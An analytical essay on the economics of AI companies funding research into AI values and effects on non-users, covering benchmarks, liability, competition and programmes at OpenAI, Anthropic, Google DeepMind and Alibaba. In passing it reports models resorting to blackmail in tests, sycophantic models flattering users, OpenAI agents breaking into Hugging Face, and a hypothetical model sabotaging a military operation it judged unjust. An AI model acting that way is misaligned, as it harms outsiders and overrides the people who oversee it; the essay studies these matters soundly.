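Kutasov and colleagues found that training their model to advise people made it behave better when it had to act for itself, which gives some reason for hope. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts partly agree, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on close copies of a test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate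 audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Lindsey's account deserves more weight as a guide to what a company can usually expect, because Kutasov and colleagues wrote about techniques that had worked surprisingly well and experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Where training on one kind of behaviour carries over poorly to others, a company has to work on each kind separately, and it will probably start with those its customers notice. Work done for customers would then protect non-users much less.

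### Why firms do research they can't keep

In 1990 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg asked why some firms spend their own money on basic research. One of his answers was that they often do it unintentionally. In the early 1930s Bell Laboratories asked Karl Jansky to find out what was causing static on transatlantic radio telephone calls. He discovered that some of it came from the Milky Way, which began radio astronomy. Anthropic's work on blackmail is a similar, smaller example. The company wanted to fix a fault in its models and arrived at a general finding about teaching reasons as well as actions.

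Rosenberg also argued that firms have to spend money to use published research, because they need people who can understand it, judge it and see where it applies. The best way to have such people is to let them do research. They also hear about new work early because other researchers want to talk to them. An AI company without anyone trained in ethics would struggle to tell which papers on honesty were worth building into a model. This is a good reason to employ some philosophers, but not to fund every study that would benefit society, since a few good readers can keep up with a large literature.

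Researchers' expertise is the one output that is plainly rival, because a researcher who spends the day on one company's model can't spend it on another's. Companies also compete for this expertise. OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the interpretability start-up Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of a former OpenAI researcher there, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is not values research, but a specialist in AI character could presumably change employers just as easily.

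Know-how may also become less scarce. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults such as deception and flattery. They gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks, and the best of the agents' methods beat the researchers' methods. Starting the agents off with human ideas did not help. All ten faults had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their own progress. Nobody has a benchmark for whether an assistant should consider the neighbour's side, so experience with such questions may stay valuable for longer.

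### Tests that wear out

Any number of companies can run the same behavioural test, and some of the tools are free, such as Bloom, an open-source tool listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. But a test loses its value once developers train models for its questions, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates. Training data may also include descriptions of a test. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario.

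Esposito and Zhang's model of benchmark production accounts for benchmarks losing validity over time. In the model, a system's score is its true quality, plus a systematic bias, plus random noise divided by the benchmark's validity. If validity halves, the variance of the noise term quadruples. A question adds most to validity when it is about as hard as the best models can manage and developers have had no chance to prepare for it. As models improve, the producer has to write harder questions, which fewer experts are able to write.

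In the model, the appropriability parameter α is the fraction of a benchmark's value that its producer captures. It plays the same role as s in the worked example, so the producer invests too little. The model also predicts that firms will pay to influence which questions a benchmark contains, and will pay more as more depends on the score. The market would then supply too few independent tests and too many that make companies look good. A company might pay for a test of how considerate its assistant is to users, but show no interest in one that counts unfair letters to landlords.

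Esposito and Zhang have data on costs, but not on how much of a good question's value its producer captures. On a platform that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI, the premium over workers' usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that good questions are expensive, but difficulty is an awkward measure for tests of values, where the main obstacle is often agreeing on the right answer.

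Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping a test's live questions secret while publishing how an independent body chose them. The public would then benefit from trustworthy scores without seeing the test. Publishing the whole test could destroy some of the value that makes it worth funding.

### Publishing and withholding

A company gives up little by publishing its specification, because a competitor still needs the means to train a model on it. A published specification also helps users who get a strange answer tell whether the company intended it. TechInformed's *Anthropic unveils new constitution to guide Claude’s behaviour* reports that Anthropic wanted outsiders to be able to make this distinction. Publication may also help a company's reputation and put its researchers in contact with others.

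*On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post from 2025, collects reasons for keeping results private. A company may want to be known as the only safe one, or to be ready for tighter regulation before its competitors are. It may also expect criticism for not using a remedy that it has found but considers too expensive. Better reasons are that describing a successful attack on a model helps other attackers, and that writing up results properly takes time a busy team may not have. The post expresses confidence that the leading companies keep some safety research to themselves, but much less confidence about why.

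Employees' accounts in the post differ. One OpenAI researcher said the company published most of its work relevant to existential risk, while a former colleague recalled pushback against publishing research that drew attention to such risks. A senior technical employee at Anthropic said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. These are a few people's impressions, mostly about safety research in general.

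Some of the better reasons for secrecy hardly apply to values research, since a study of complaints to landlords won't help anyone attack a model. Companies are more likely to hold back results because they are embarrassing. A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the post's author that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. A company would face that difficulty if it found that its assistant often helped tenants make unfair accusations, and it had no agreed rule to put in place.

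### Product development or a gift to everyone else

Some of this work looks like ordinary product development. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a single team that trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless and also researches its ideal persona. Customers buy that persona along with the model's other abilities. Companies also face commercial pressure over behaviour that harms outsiders when the harm is conspicuous. Lindsey writes that incidents including exploits directed at real people and systems have increased the need to investigate why models misbehave, and that the interpretability team has invested heavily in this work.

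The opposite view is that this describes the engineering but leaves out the central question of which values to choose. Patents and secret training data can't stop competitors from copying that choice, so whoever funds the research behind it would earn almost nothing.

The pessimistic view is too strong for questions a company cannot avoid. Its assistant will do something when the tenant asks for a letter, so the company needs a rule it can defend, and paying for one is a normal cost of making the product. But the company may need only an adequate rule. A better rule would mostly benefit the neighbour, so the pessimistic view seems right about paying for that improvement, except to the extent that it helps the company's reputation or prevents lawsuits.

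A company could find out how much its customers care by giving some users an assistant that writes the letter as asked and others one that first asks for the neighbour's side, then comparing how many stay. If the second version kept more customers, research on how to treat neighbours would pay for itself. If both kept the same number, the company would have no commercial reason to find out which was fairer, and if the second lost customers, it would have a reason to avoid the question.

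## How far brand, trust and liability motives reach

Besides wanting to keep customers, a company might care about the neighbour because it fears a scandal, wants to hire people with a conscience, or expects to end up in court. For any of these motives to lead the company to fund values research, four things have to happen in turn. The assistant treats someone well or badly, somebody notices, the company gains or loses money as a result, and the company decides that research is the best response.

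In the case of the tenant's letter, almost any step in this chain could fail. The neighbour may never learn that an assistant wrote it. If the neighbour finds out and complains, the company loses nothing unless a customer, a journalist or a court takes an interest. Even then, the company can add a warning message or apologise, and either would cost less than researching what a fair letter would say.

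| Motive | Who has to notice | Where it tends to fail for non-users | Where it tends to fail for future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer demand | Users | Many users prefer an assistant that takes their side | Users can't see effects decades away |
| Public trust | Journalists and the public | Small acts of unfairness rarely make news | There is nothing to report yet |
| Business buyers | Purchasing and legal staff | They mostly check for risks to their own organisation | Contracts last only a few years |
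| Recruitment | Employees and applicants | A good reputation may satisfy them | Only some of them think that far ahead |
| Liability | Victims, their lawyers and attorneys general | Each loss is small and hard to prove | Nobody exists yet who could sue |

### Approving of one car and buying another

Some of the clearest evidence on consumer demand comes from driverless cars. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2016) asked Americans about situations in which a car could save either its passengers or people on the road. Participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that would always protect their passengers.

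The 2015 preprint by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan reports six online studies. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second study, with 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians, and only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

The third study asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car. When they pictured a family member beside them, their median likelihood of buying a car that protected its passengers was 50 on a scale up to 100. The median fell to 19 for a car that would sacrifice both of them, although they still leaned towards calling the sacrifice moral. The fourth study gave 267 people 100 points to divide among different programs. A program that would kill the passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in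 other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

A law could make everyone buy the same kind of car, but participants disliked that too. In the last study, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues worried that regulation, by delaying a safer technology, might cause more deaths than it prevented.

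These people were paid 25 cents each to say what they would do, at a time when driverless cars were new to almost everyone, and the preprint warns that the gap might not last. The gap also depended on who was in the car. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that people who imagined riding alone still slightly preferred to buy the car that minimised casualties, and that most cars carry only a driver. An assistant that asks its user to consider a neighbour also demands much less than a car that would drive its passenger into a wall, so users might accept the assistant more readily.

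Surveys of AI products show a similar gap. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) described 12 uses for such agents, and in every case people were much happier for others to have the service than to use it themselves. The parallel with the cars is loose, because declining to use such an agent doesn't necessarily burden anyone else. But a company that asked people whether considerate assistants should exist would probably overestimate how many it could sell.

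### Choosing the assistant that takes your side

The research closest to a test of the tenant's letter is on sycophancy, an assistant's habit of agreeing with users and flattering them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 AI models descriptions of things people had done or were thinking of doing. The models endorsed the person's actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. Some descriptions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. When the forum's users had judged that they were, the models still endorsed their actions 51 per cent of the time.

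Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant. Those who talked to the sycophantic assistant were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the assistant more and were more inclined to use it again. The 2025 preprint of this work by Cheng, Lee and colleagues also reports that people rated the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, and that these answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

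Customers therefore seem to like an assistant slightly better when it doesn't mention the neighbour. But the two assistants also differed in how readily they agreed with the user, which may explain some of the preference. A friendly, non-judgemental question about the neighbour might put off fewer people.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant. Afterwards, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected from an even split. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say they chose their assistant because it gave the most useful advice. The remaining 45 per cent would be a large market for a company that wanted a reputation for candour. But that company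 would protect only the people its own users complain about, and someone with a grudge may be especially unlikely to choose its assistant.

People may also have reasons other than selfishness for turning down an assistant that helps others. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) had people negotiate in groups with help from an AI that advised them, coached them or acted as their delegate. The delegate produced the highest welfare, but more people wanted the adviser for another game (107) than the delegate (47) or the coach (37). Many of those who preferred the adviser mentioned trust and control. A considerate assistant might sell better if users could see and overrule what it did for other people, though those people would gain nothing whenever users overruled it.

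*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that 49 per cent of respondents wanted truthfulness, more than twice as many as wanted anything else. This should help the neighbour a little, because a truthful assistant won't invent accusations. But 18 per cent objected to AI that is biased or influences users' opinions, and some users may see an assistant that speaks up for an absent person that way.

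None of these people had to pay for the assistant they preferred. The evidence suggests that demand for consideration towards others exists but is weak, and that people often want support more.

### Whose reputation is at stake

Trust seems to bring in paying customers. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey on AI agents for everyday tasks, the odds that someone would pay a monthly fee rose by a factor of about 1.5 for each unit of trust in AI. Among people willing to pay, those with more trust did not offer significantly more. A company that earns trust can expect more subscribers but probably not a higher price. The sums are small, with a median of $8.99 a month for help at work and $2 for emotional support.

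The survey measured trust in AI generally, which is a problem for the idea that companies will fund research to protect their reputations. If one company's good conduct makes people more comfortable with AI, some of the new customers will go to its competitors. A scandal can also hurt the whole industry. Reputation is then partly a public good among the companies, so each has a reason to let the others protect it.

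Companies still care about their reputations, and fear of headlines is probably a strong motive to prevent spectacular harm. But it is a weak motive to prevent harm that consists of many small wrongs. A newspaper might report that an assistant helped someone plan a murder, but it won't report that 3 per cent of the letters an assistant wrote to landlords were somewhat unfair unless somebody has counted them. The company is best placed to do that, but it has less reason than anyone else to want the number known.

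Reputation is weaker still as a motive to protect future people. Suppose a company expects a careless choice today to cost it $1 billion in lost goodwill in 50 years. If it discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, it will pay no more than about $8.5 million now to avoid that loss. The managers who make that decision will also have retired before anyone finds out whether they were right.

### Business buyers and employees

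Businesses buy more AI than individuals do and have lawyers to read the terms. *What Kind of Person Is Your AI?*, by the law firm Baker Botts, advises them to treat a model's character as they would a job applicant's, and to ask whether the vendor publishes a specification of how its models behave and whether outsiders have tested them. The firm also says that most organisations still ask only whether the product works, though this is a lawyer's impression offered to prospective clients, not a survey finding.

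A business often has duties to people who never chose the AI. A hospital that buys software to summarise consultations must look after its patients, so it will care about how the software affects them. Such duties can give the seller a commercial reason to consider some people who don't use its product. But they don't cover every non-user, and some buyers, such as debt collectors, may prefer an assistant that is hard on the people it writes to.

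Baker Botts considers three questions about a model's character most important: whether it pursues its goal by appropriate means, whether it behaves the same whether or not it appears to be monitored, and whether it stays within its authority. A model could pass on all three and still write the unfair letter, because they mostly concern whether the buyer can rely on it. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, they concern direct alignment much more than social alignment. Governments are also buyers and could ask different questions.

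Employees may be the most promising of these audiences because they see what outsiders can't, including test results and the problems their managers have put off. As an invented example, suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and serious work on values persuades 20 of them to stay each year who would otherwise leave. If replacing each one costs $500,000, the work saves the company $10 million a year, enough to fund a sizeable team of philosophers.

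This motive doesn't depend on customers, so it could fund research on future people if enough staff cared about them. But it ties the budget to what one group of well-paid specialists finds important, and nobody has measured how many would leave if the company neglected the issue. A company may also reassure them with an impressive team that has little say over the product. MacAskill and Davidson mention that staff can resist changing what they have done in the past. People hired for a company's present values may therefore later resist better ones.

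### What a lawsuit would cost

The law can make a company pay for harm to people it would otherwise ignore. How much this influences its spending depends on a simple product:

expected cost = chance of the harm × size of the harm × chance that the victims recover their losses.

In an invented example, a company can prevent two harms that are otherwise certain to happen. The first would cost a single user $10 million, and the user would have a 50 per cent chance of recovering it from the company, so the company's expected cost is $5 million. The second would cost society $1 billion, spread over 100 million people who lose $10 each, with a 0.1 per cent chance that they recover it, so the company's expected cost is $1 million. The second harm is 100 times as large, but the company has five times as much reason to prevent the first.

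In the earlier worked example, a firm that received a share s of the benefit spent 100s² million dollars on research. Here, the chance of recovery takes the place of s. If research prevented harm at the rate assumed in that example, and avoiding lawsuits were the firm's only motive, it would spend $25 million on research into harms with a 50 per cent chance of recovery and $100 on research into harms with a 0.1 per cent chance.

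Several features of the law keep that chance low for non-users. A person generally needs standing to bring a case, which usually means showing that they have suffered a kind of injury the court recognises. The neighbour who loses a home could probably show this, but someone whose country has become slightly more polarised could not. People not yet born can't sue, and the company may no longer exist by the time they can.

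The neighbour must also prove causation. The assistant drafted the letter, but the tenant chose to send it and the landlord chose to act on it, so both are more obvious people to blame. To show that a different rule would have saved the home, the neighbour would need evidence of what the assistant would have written under that rule. Values research could supply that evidence, which is one reason a company might prefer that the research be done by someone else or not at all.

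Where each person loses only $10, nobody will hire a lawyer alone. Courts in some countries let many people sue together, which makes recovery more likely, but the members of the group still have to show that they suffered the same sort of wrong. That may be hard to show if a million people received letters that were unfair in different ways.

Liability is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what a company could pay. A company worth $50 billion would lose no more from a $500 billion judgment than from a $50 billion one, so it has no financial reason to worry about the difference. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a theoretical model to argue that well-designed private liability could still deter companies from releasing unsafe systems, even when the possible harm is existential.

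### When a state sues for the public

A government can avoid the problem of standing by suing on the public's behalf. California did so on November 16, 2026, over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The plaintiff in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is the People of the State of California, so the case doesn't depend on finding an injured customer. The complaint describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

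Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General objects that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's experiments. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

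The suit shows that harm to outsiders can cost a company money even if no customer complains, but someone has to notice the harm first. Hugging Face noticed the attack and told OpenAI about it, whereas the tenant's neighbour has no server logs to check. Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI, but over harm to children and adults from what ChatGPT had told its users. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes one of those suits, over OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT to the public, including children, while allegedly concealing its risks.

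Even if California wins, the case may do little for values research. OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was a failure of direct alignment, and the obvious remedies are better isolation and monitoring. It doesn't take values research to see that the attack was wrong. A case in which an assistant harmed outsiders by doing what its maker intended would give companies a much better reason to study what they should intend.

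The suit could also make some companies warier of research. California accuses OpenAI of acting *knowingly* and of making deceptive promises about safety. A company that studies how often its assistant helps with unfair accusations creates evidence that a plaintiff can use, and one that promises to be fair to non-users could be accused of deception if it breaks that promise. Courts can correct for this by penalising companies that should have known about a harm, not only those that did. Baker Botts expects published specifications and independent tests to influence what counts as reasonable care. If so, one company's research could raise the standard for all of them, which helps the public but gives each company another reason not to do the research first.

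### Whether competition leaves companies a choice

The motives discussed so far seem too weak to make companies pay for much work on non-users. The sceptics whom MacAskill and Davidson answer go further. They expect competition and users to override most of what a company decides about AI character. Companies need profits, satisfied users and public approval, and governments want military power. These pressures may push every company towards the same very helpful and perhaps flattering assistant, or towards one that each user can customise. Users can also ignore an assistant's advice, trick it, split a forbidden task into innocent parts or retrain it. If the sceptics are right, a company has little reason to pay for research on what character its AI should have, because it has little control over the outcome.

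MacAskill and Davidson reply first that the constraints are loose. Companies with different cultures can all succeed, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ. When AI becomes very powerful, only one or a few companies may lead, and change may come too fast for companies to suffer in the market for choices that make little difference to profit. Users are also often unsure what they want. Someone who asks an AI how to vote may not have decided how to think about the question, and would be content with many kinds of answer.

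They also argue that some changes would cost companies almost nothing and could do a lot of good. Users might be mildly annoyed when an assistant encourages them to reflect on their values, but not enough to switch. Their third reply is that the first AI systems people use will shape what they expect of later ones (path dependence). Public opinion on nuclear power and facial recognition has shifted considerably, and opinion on AI may still be easy to shift. The public might come to criticise companies that let customers remove a model's ethical limits, or to accept the practice as normal.

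The last reply is that research can smooth a transition that will happen anyway. Once AI is powerful enough to help overthrow a government, governments will make demands about its character. In one of MacAskill and Davidson's scenarios, a model of excellent character judges a military operation unjust and sabotages it. The president calls it an ideological weapon, and the armed forces switch to a competitor's model that just follows instructions. In a better version, the company has already agreed on clear rules with both political parties, and the model helps with the operation. MacAskill and Davidson call this approach "compromise alignment".

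These replies are arguments about what is possible, supported mostly by examples. A theoretical model of competition offers a way to test them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. In the model, when more firms share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

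In one economic model, firms race to build AGI once the market passes a certain size, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the economists behind it work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. But in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

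The economists consider a disaster that would also ruin the firm. An unfair letter to a landlord would not ruin the firm, so a company in a race has even less reason of its own to study that kind of unfairness. But the economists also assume that safety slows a firm down, while experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that some work on a model's values improves the product.

This comparison supports only part of the reply about loose constraints. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would agree that a market with fewer firms leaves more room for caution. But a race fast enough to stop the market from weeding out odd AI characters also makes managers resent employing researchers who don't help them win. A company might then be free to choose among several characters but never have time to choose well.

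Companies under competitive pressure are more likely to adopt changes that cost them little. Once someone has worked out how an assistant should behave in a constitutional crisis, adopting the answer barely affects a company's ability to compete. But a change with a negligible effect on profit also gives the company no reason to look for it, so the company might accept a finished rule from an outsider but would be unlikely to commission one.

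Path dependence makes early research more valuable to society but not to the company that pays for it. The model doesn't cover how choices persist, but if they do, both hurried and careful choices will persist.

The idea of smoothing the transition gets the most support. In the model, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. As Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, firms may support regulation because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A specification that companies and governments agreed on and outsiders could check might do something similar for AI character, since no company would lose a contract by following it. Someone would first have to find out what all those parties could accept, and every company has a reason to hope that another will pay for that work.

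## What AI companies have funded

AI companies have paid for some research on AI values, although they have little reason to. In the programmes they have documented best, they ask members of the public how an AI should behave, but company staff decide what to do with the answers.

### Ten grants for democratic experiments

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to try its method on at least 500 people, publish a report by October and release its code for anyone to use. The results would not bind the company, at least at first. OpenAI suggested eight questions, such as whether an assistant should give medical advice or emotional support. Most were about what an assistant should say to its user, but one was about whether models should identify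 people in photographs, who may never have used the models.

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries for its grant program. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) acknowledges that far more teams were qualified than the ten OpenAI funded. This is fairly direct evidence of a funding shortfall, because money limited the number of projects, not a lack of capable people. It doesn't show how valuable the unfunded projects would have been.

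One of the ten teams, Collective Dialogues, helped Americans draft policies for AI assistants. Every policy won more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike, even on vaccines. But each session included a few people who felt strongly that assistants should never refuse certain questions, and the majority outvoted them. Samuelson's sum should include their losses too, but a support figure of 72 per cent doesn't measure how strongly opponents objected.

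Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a company can't pay for one study and rely on its results for years. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and optimists were more enthusiastic about how models behaved, so a cheap online survey will probably overstate public approval of a company's models. Reaching a wider range of people is harder. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, held discussions in person as well as online, but speech-recognition software transcribed Tagalog and other local languages poorly.

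The grants' clearest effect on OpenAI was the Collective Alignment team, which the company set up afterward to build public input into its models. When VentureBeat interviewed the team in January 2024, it had one researcher and one product manager, who hoped to hire two more people.

### A thousand opinions on the Model Spec

By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements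 were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. The ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so its rankings might have matched those of many participants whatever the Model Spec said. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and all participants had to be able to read English.

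Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the results, quotes one accepted amendment. The amendment clarifies that ChatGPT may write political content for a broad audience about any topic, politician or party, as long as the content doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. The reviewers deferred a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults. Many participants supported it and OpenAI had already intended to move that way, but the company wanted more research and better safeguards first. Many participants also wanted ChatGPT to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI rejected this because it could allow political targeting of individuals on a large scale.

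LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) takes decisions to overrule survey respondents as a sign that companies, not the public, still determine an AI's fundamental values. That is true, but here OpenAI used its power to protect people outside the conversation. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and OpenAI notes that the survey recorded individual preferences, which did not necessarily account for wider social effects. A tailored political message may seem harmless to the person who asks for it, but millions of them could distort an election. OpenAI put that risk ahead of what respondents wanted, which is some evidence against the view that companies simply follow their users, although an election scandal would also have hurt OpenAI.

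OpenAI announced that the amendments would appear in the next version of the Model Spec. The amendment on political content clarified an existing permission, so its effect on ChatGPT was probably small. OpenAI does not say what the survey cost. If it paid each participant $50, the total would have been about $50,000, and the researchers' time would have cost far more.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) made further use of the survey, in which participants had rated, and sometimes written, criteria for a good answer to each prompt. The researchers released about 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 prompts. They then asked 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original survey, to rank new answers. When two answers had different scores on the criteria, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.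 The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, matching it in about 75 per cent of comparisons.

In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The women, like the tenant's neighbour, are not the ones using the assistant. Participants proposed that the assistant challenge the stereotype, warn of legal penalties, and state a clear moral objection, although one criterion asked for a neutral tone. Hitzig and colleagues also condensed the proposals for each prompt into a list of up to four compatible criteria. The list for this prompt kept the challenge to the stereotype but not the moral objection. Two of its four criteria, the legal warning and the business advantages of women in leadership, appeal to the manager's own interests. People evidently think about non-users when a prompt draws attention to them, but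 some of that concern can disappear when researchers condense the answers.

### Anthropic's public constitution and its philosophers

In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic combined the statements with broad support into a "public constitution" and trained a model on it. About half of the public constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic was already using.

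The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including age and disability.

Participants disagreed over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences and rights, so the public constitution left that question out. Korinek and Balwit's account predicts gaps of this kind, and what an assistant owes the tenant's neighbour may well be one of them.

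The experimental model was for research, but the exercise also affected a commercial one. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported that it had added a principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

Anthropic relied more on experts than on votes for its 2026 constitution. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads the company's work on Claude's character, was the main author, and another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, wrote significant parts. They sought comments from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude. Anthropic expects to consult specialists in fields such as law, theology and psychology on future versions. Because the company trains its models on the document, a few philosophers on its staff have probably influenced Claude far more than the thousand voters did. Outsiders also find this kind of spending the hardest to measure,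 because it consists mainly of salaries.

### Google DeepMind and Alibaba

Google DeepMind has paid for experiments on how people choose principles for an AI. In 2023 its researchers published studies of 2,508 participants. The studies were based on the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people choose fairer rules if they don't know what position they will occupy. Participants played a game in which an AI could help members of a group, some of whom were better off than others. Those who chose a principle for the AI before learning their own position were more likely to want it to help the worst-off.

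A second project, published in 2024, tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after another philosopher. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. The system read the opinions of a small group and drafted a statement that all the members might endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. Both projects produced methods that any company could use, rather than rules for Gemini, Google's own assistant.

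In 2023 the Chinese technology company Alibaba developed CValues, a test of the values of Chinese language models. Ordinary annotators wrote questions meant to provoke unsafe answers, and specialists in eight fields, including law and psychology, wrote questions that tested a model's sense of responsibility. Alibaba's researchers defined responsibility to include a model's impact on society, which is close to social alignment. They found that most of the models did well on safety but could improve considerably on responsibility. Chinese developers have less freedom than American ones to choose their models' values, because Chinese regulations from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values".

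| Programme | Known cost | Whose views it drew on | Known effect on a commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's democratic grants, 2023 | $1 million | At least 500 people for each team, under the terms | None directly |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Unknown | About 1,000 Americans | One new principle for Claude 3 |
| Alibaba's CValues, 2023 | Unknown | Annotators and specialists in eight fields | None known |
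| Google DeepMind's two projects, 2023 and 2024 | Unknown | More than 7,500 people in all | None known |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | Unknown | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | A clearer rule on political content, probably with little effect |
| Claude's constitution, 2026 | Unknown | Staff, outside experts and earlier Claude models | Anthropic trains Claude on it |

### What became of the teams

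Several people connected with OpenAI's programmes have left. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on the grants, the survey and CoVal, left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research groups in the same month that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left.

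Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of AI ethics, also left in July, less than a year after joining. *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (Kanchwala, 2026) says she was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist and that it had not named a replacement. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* (2026) that her work included ethical approaches to developing models and debates about machine consciousness. The article also included OpenAI's reply that no single person or team is responsible for AI ethics at the company, because several research teams consider it as they build models.

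Making ethics everyone's job could work better than relying on a lone ethicist whom nobody has to listen to, but it leaves no one specifically responsible for asking what an assistant owes a neighbour.

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI closed another group, created in 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone. The group's seven employees moved to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist and has since left the company. The separate Collective Alignment team's line of work continued at least until the release of CoVal in January 2026, but it is unclear whether that team survived the later reorganisation.

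These departures don't prove that OpenAI cut its work on values. Its chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer left at about the same time, and one of Axios' sources described the changes as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. The departures do show how few people the work depends on, since a company with one ethicist has no ethics staff left if that person resigns.

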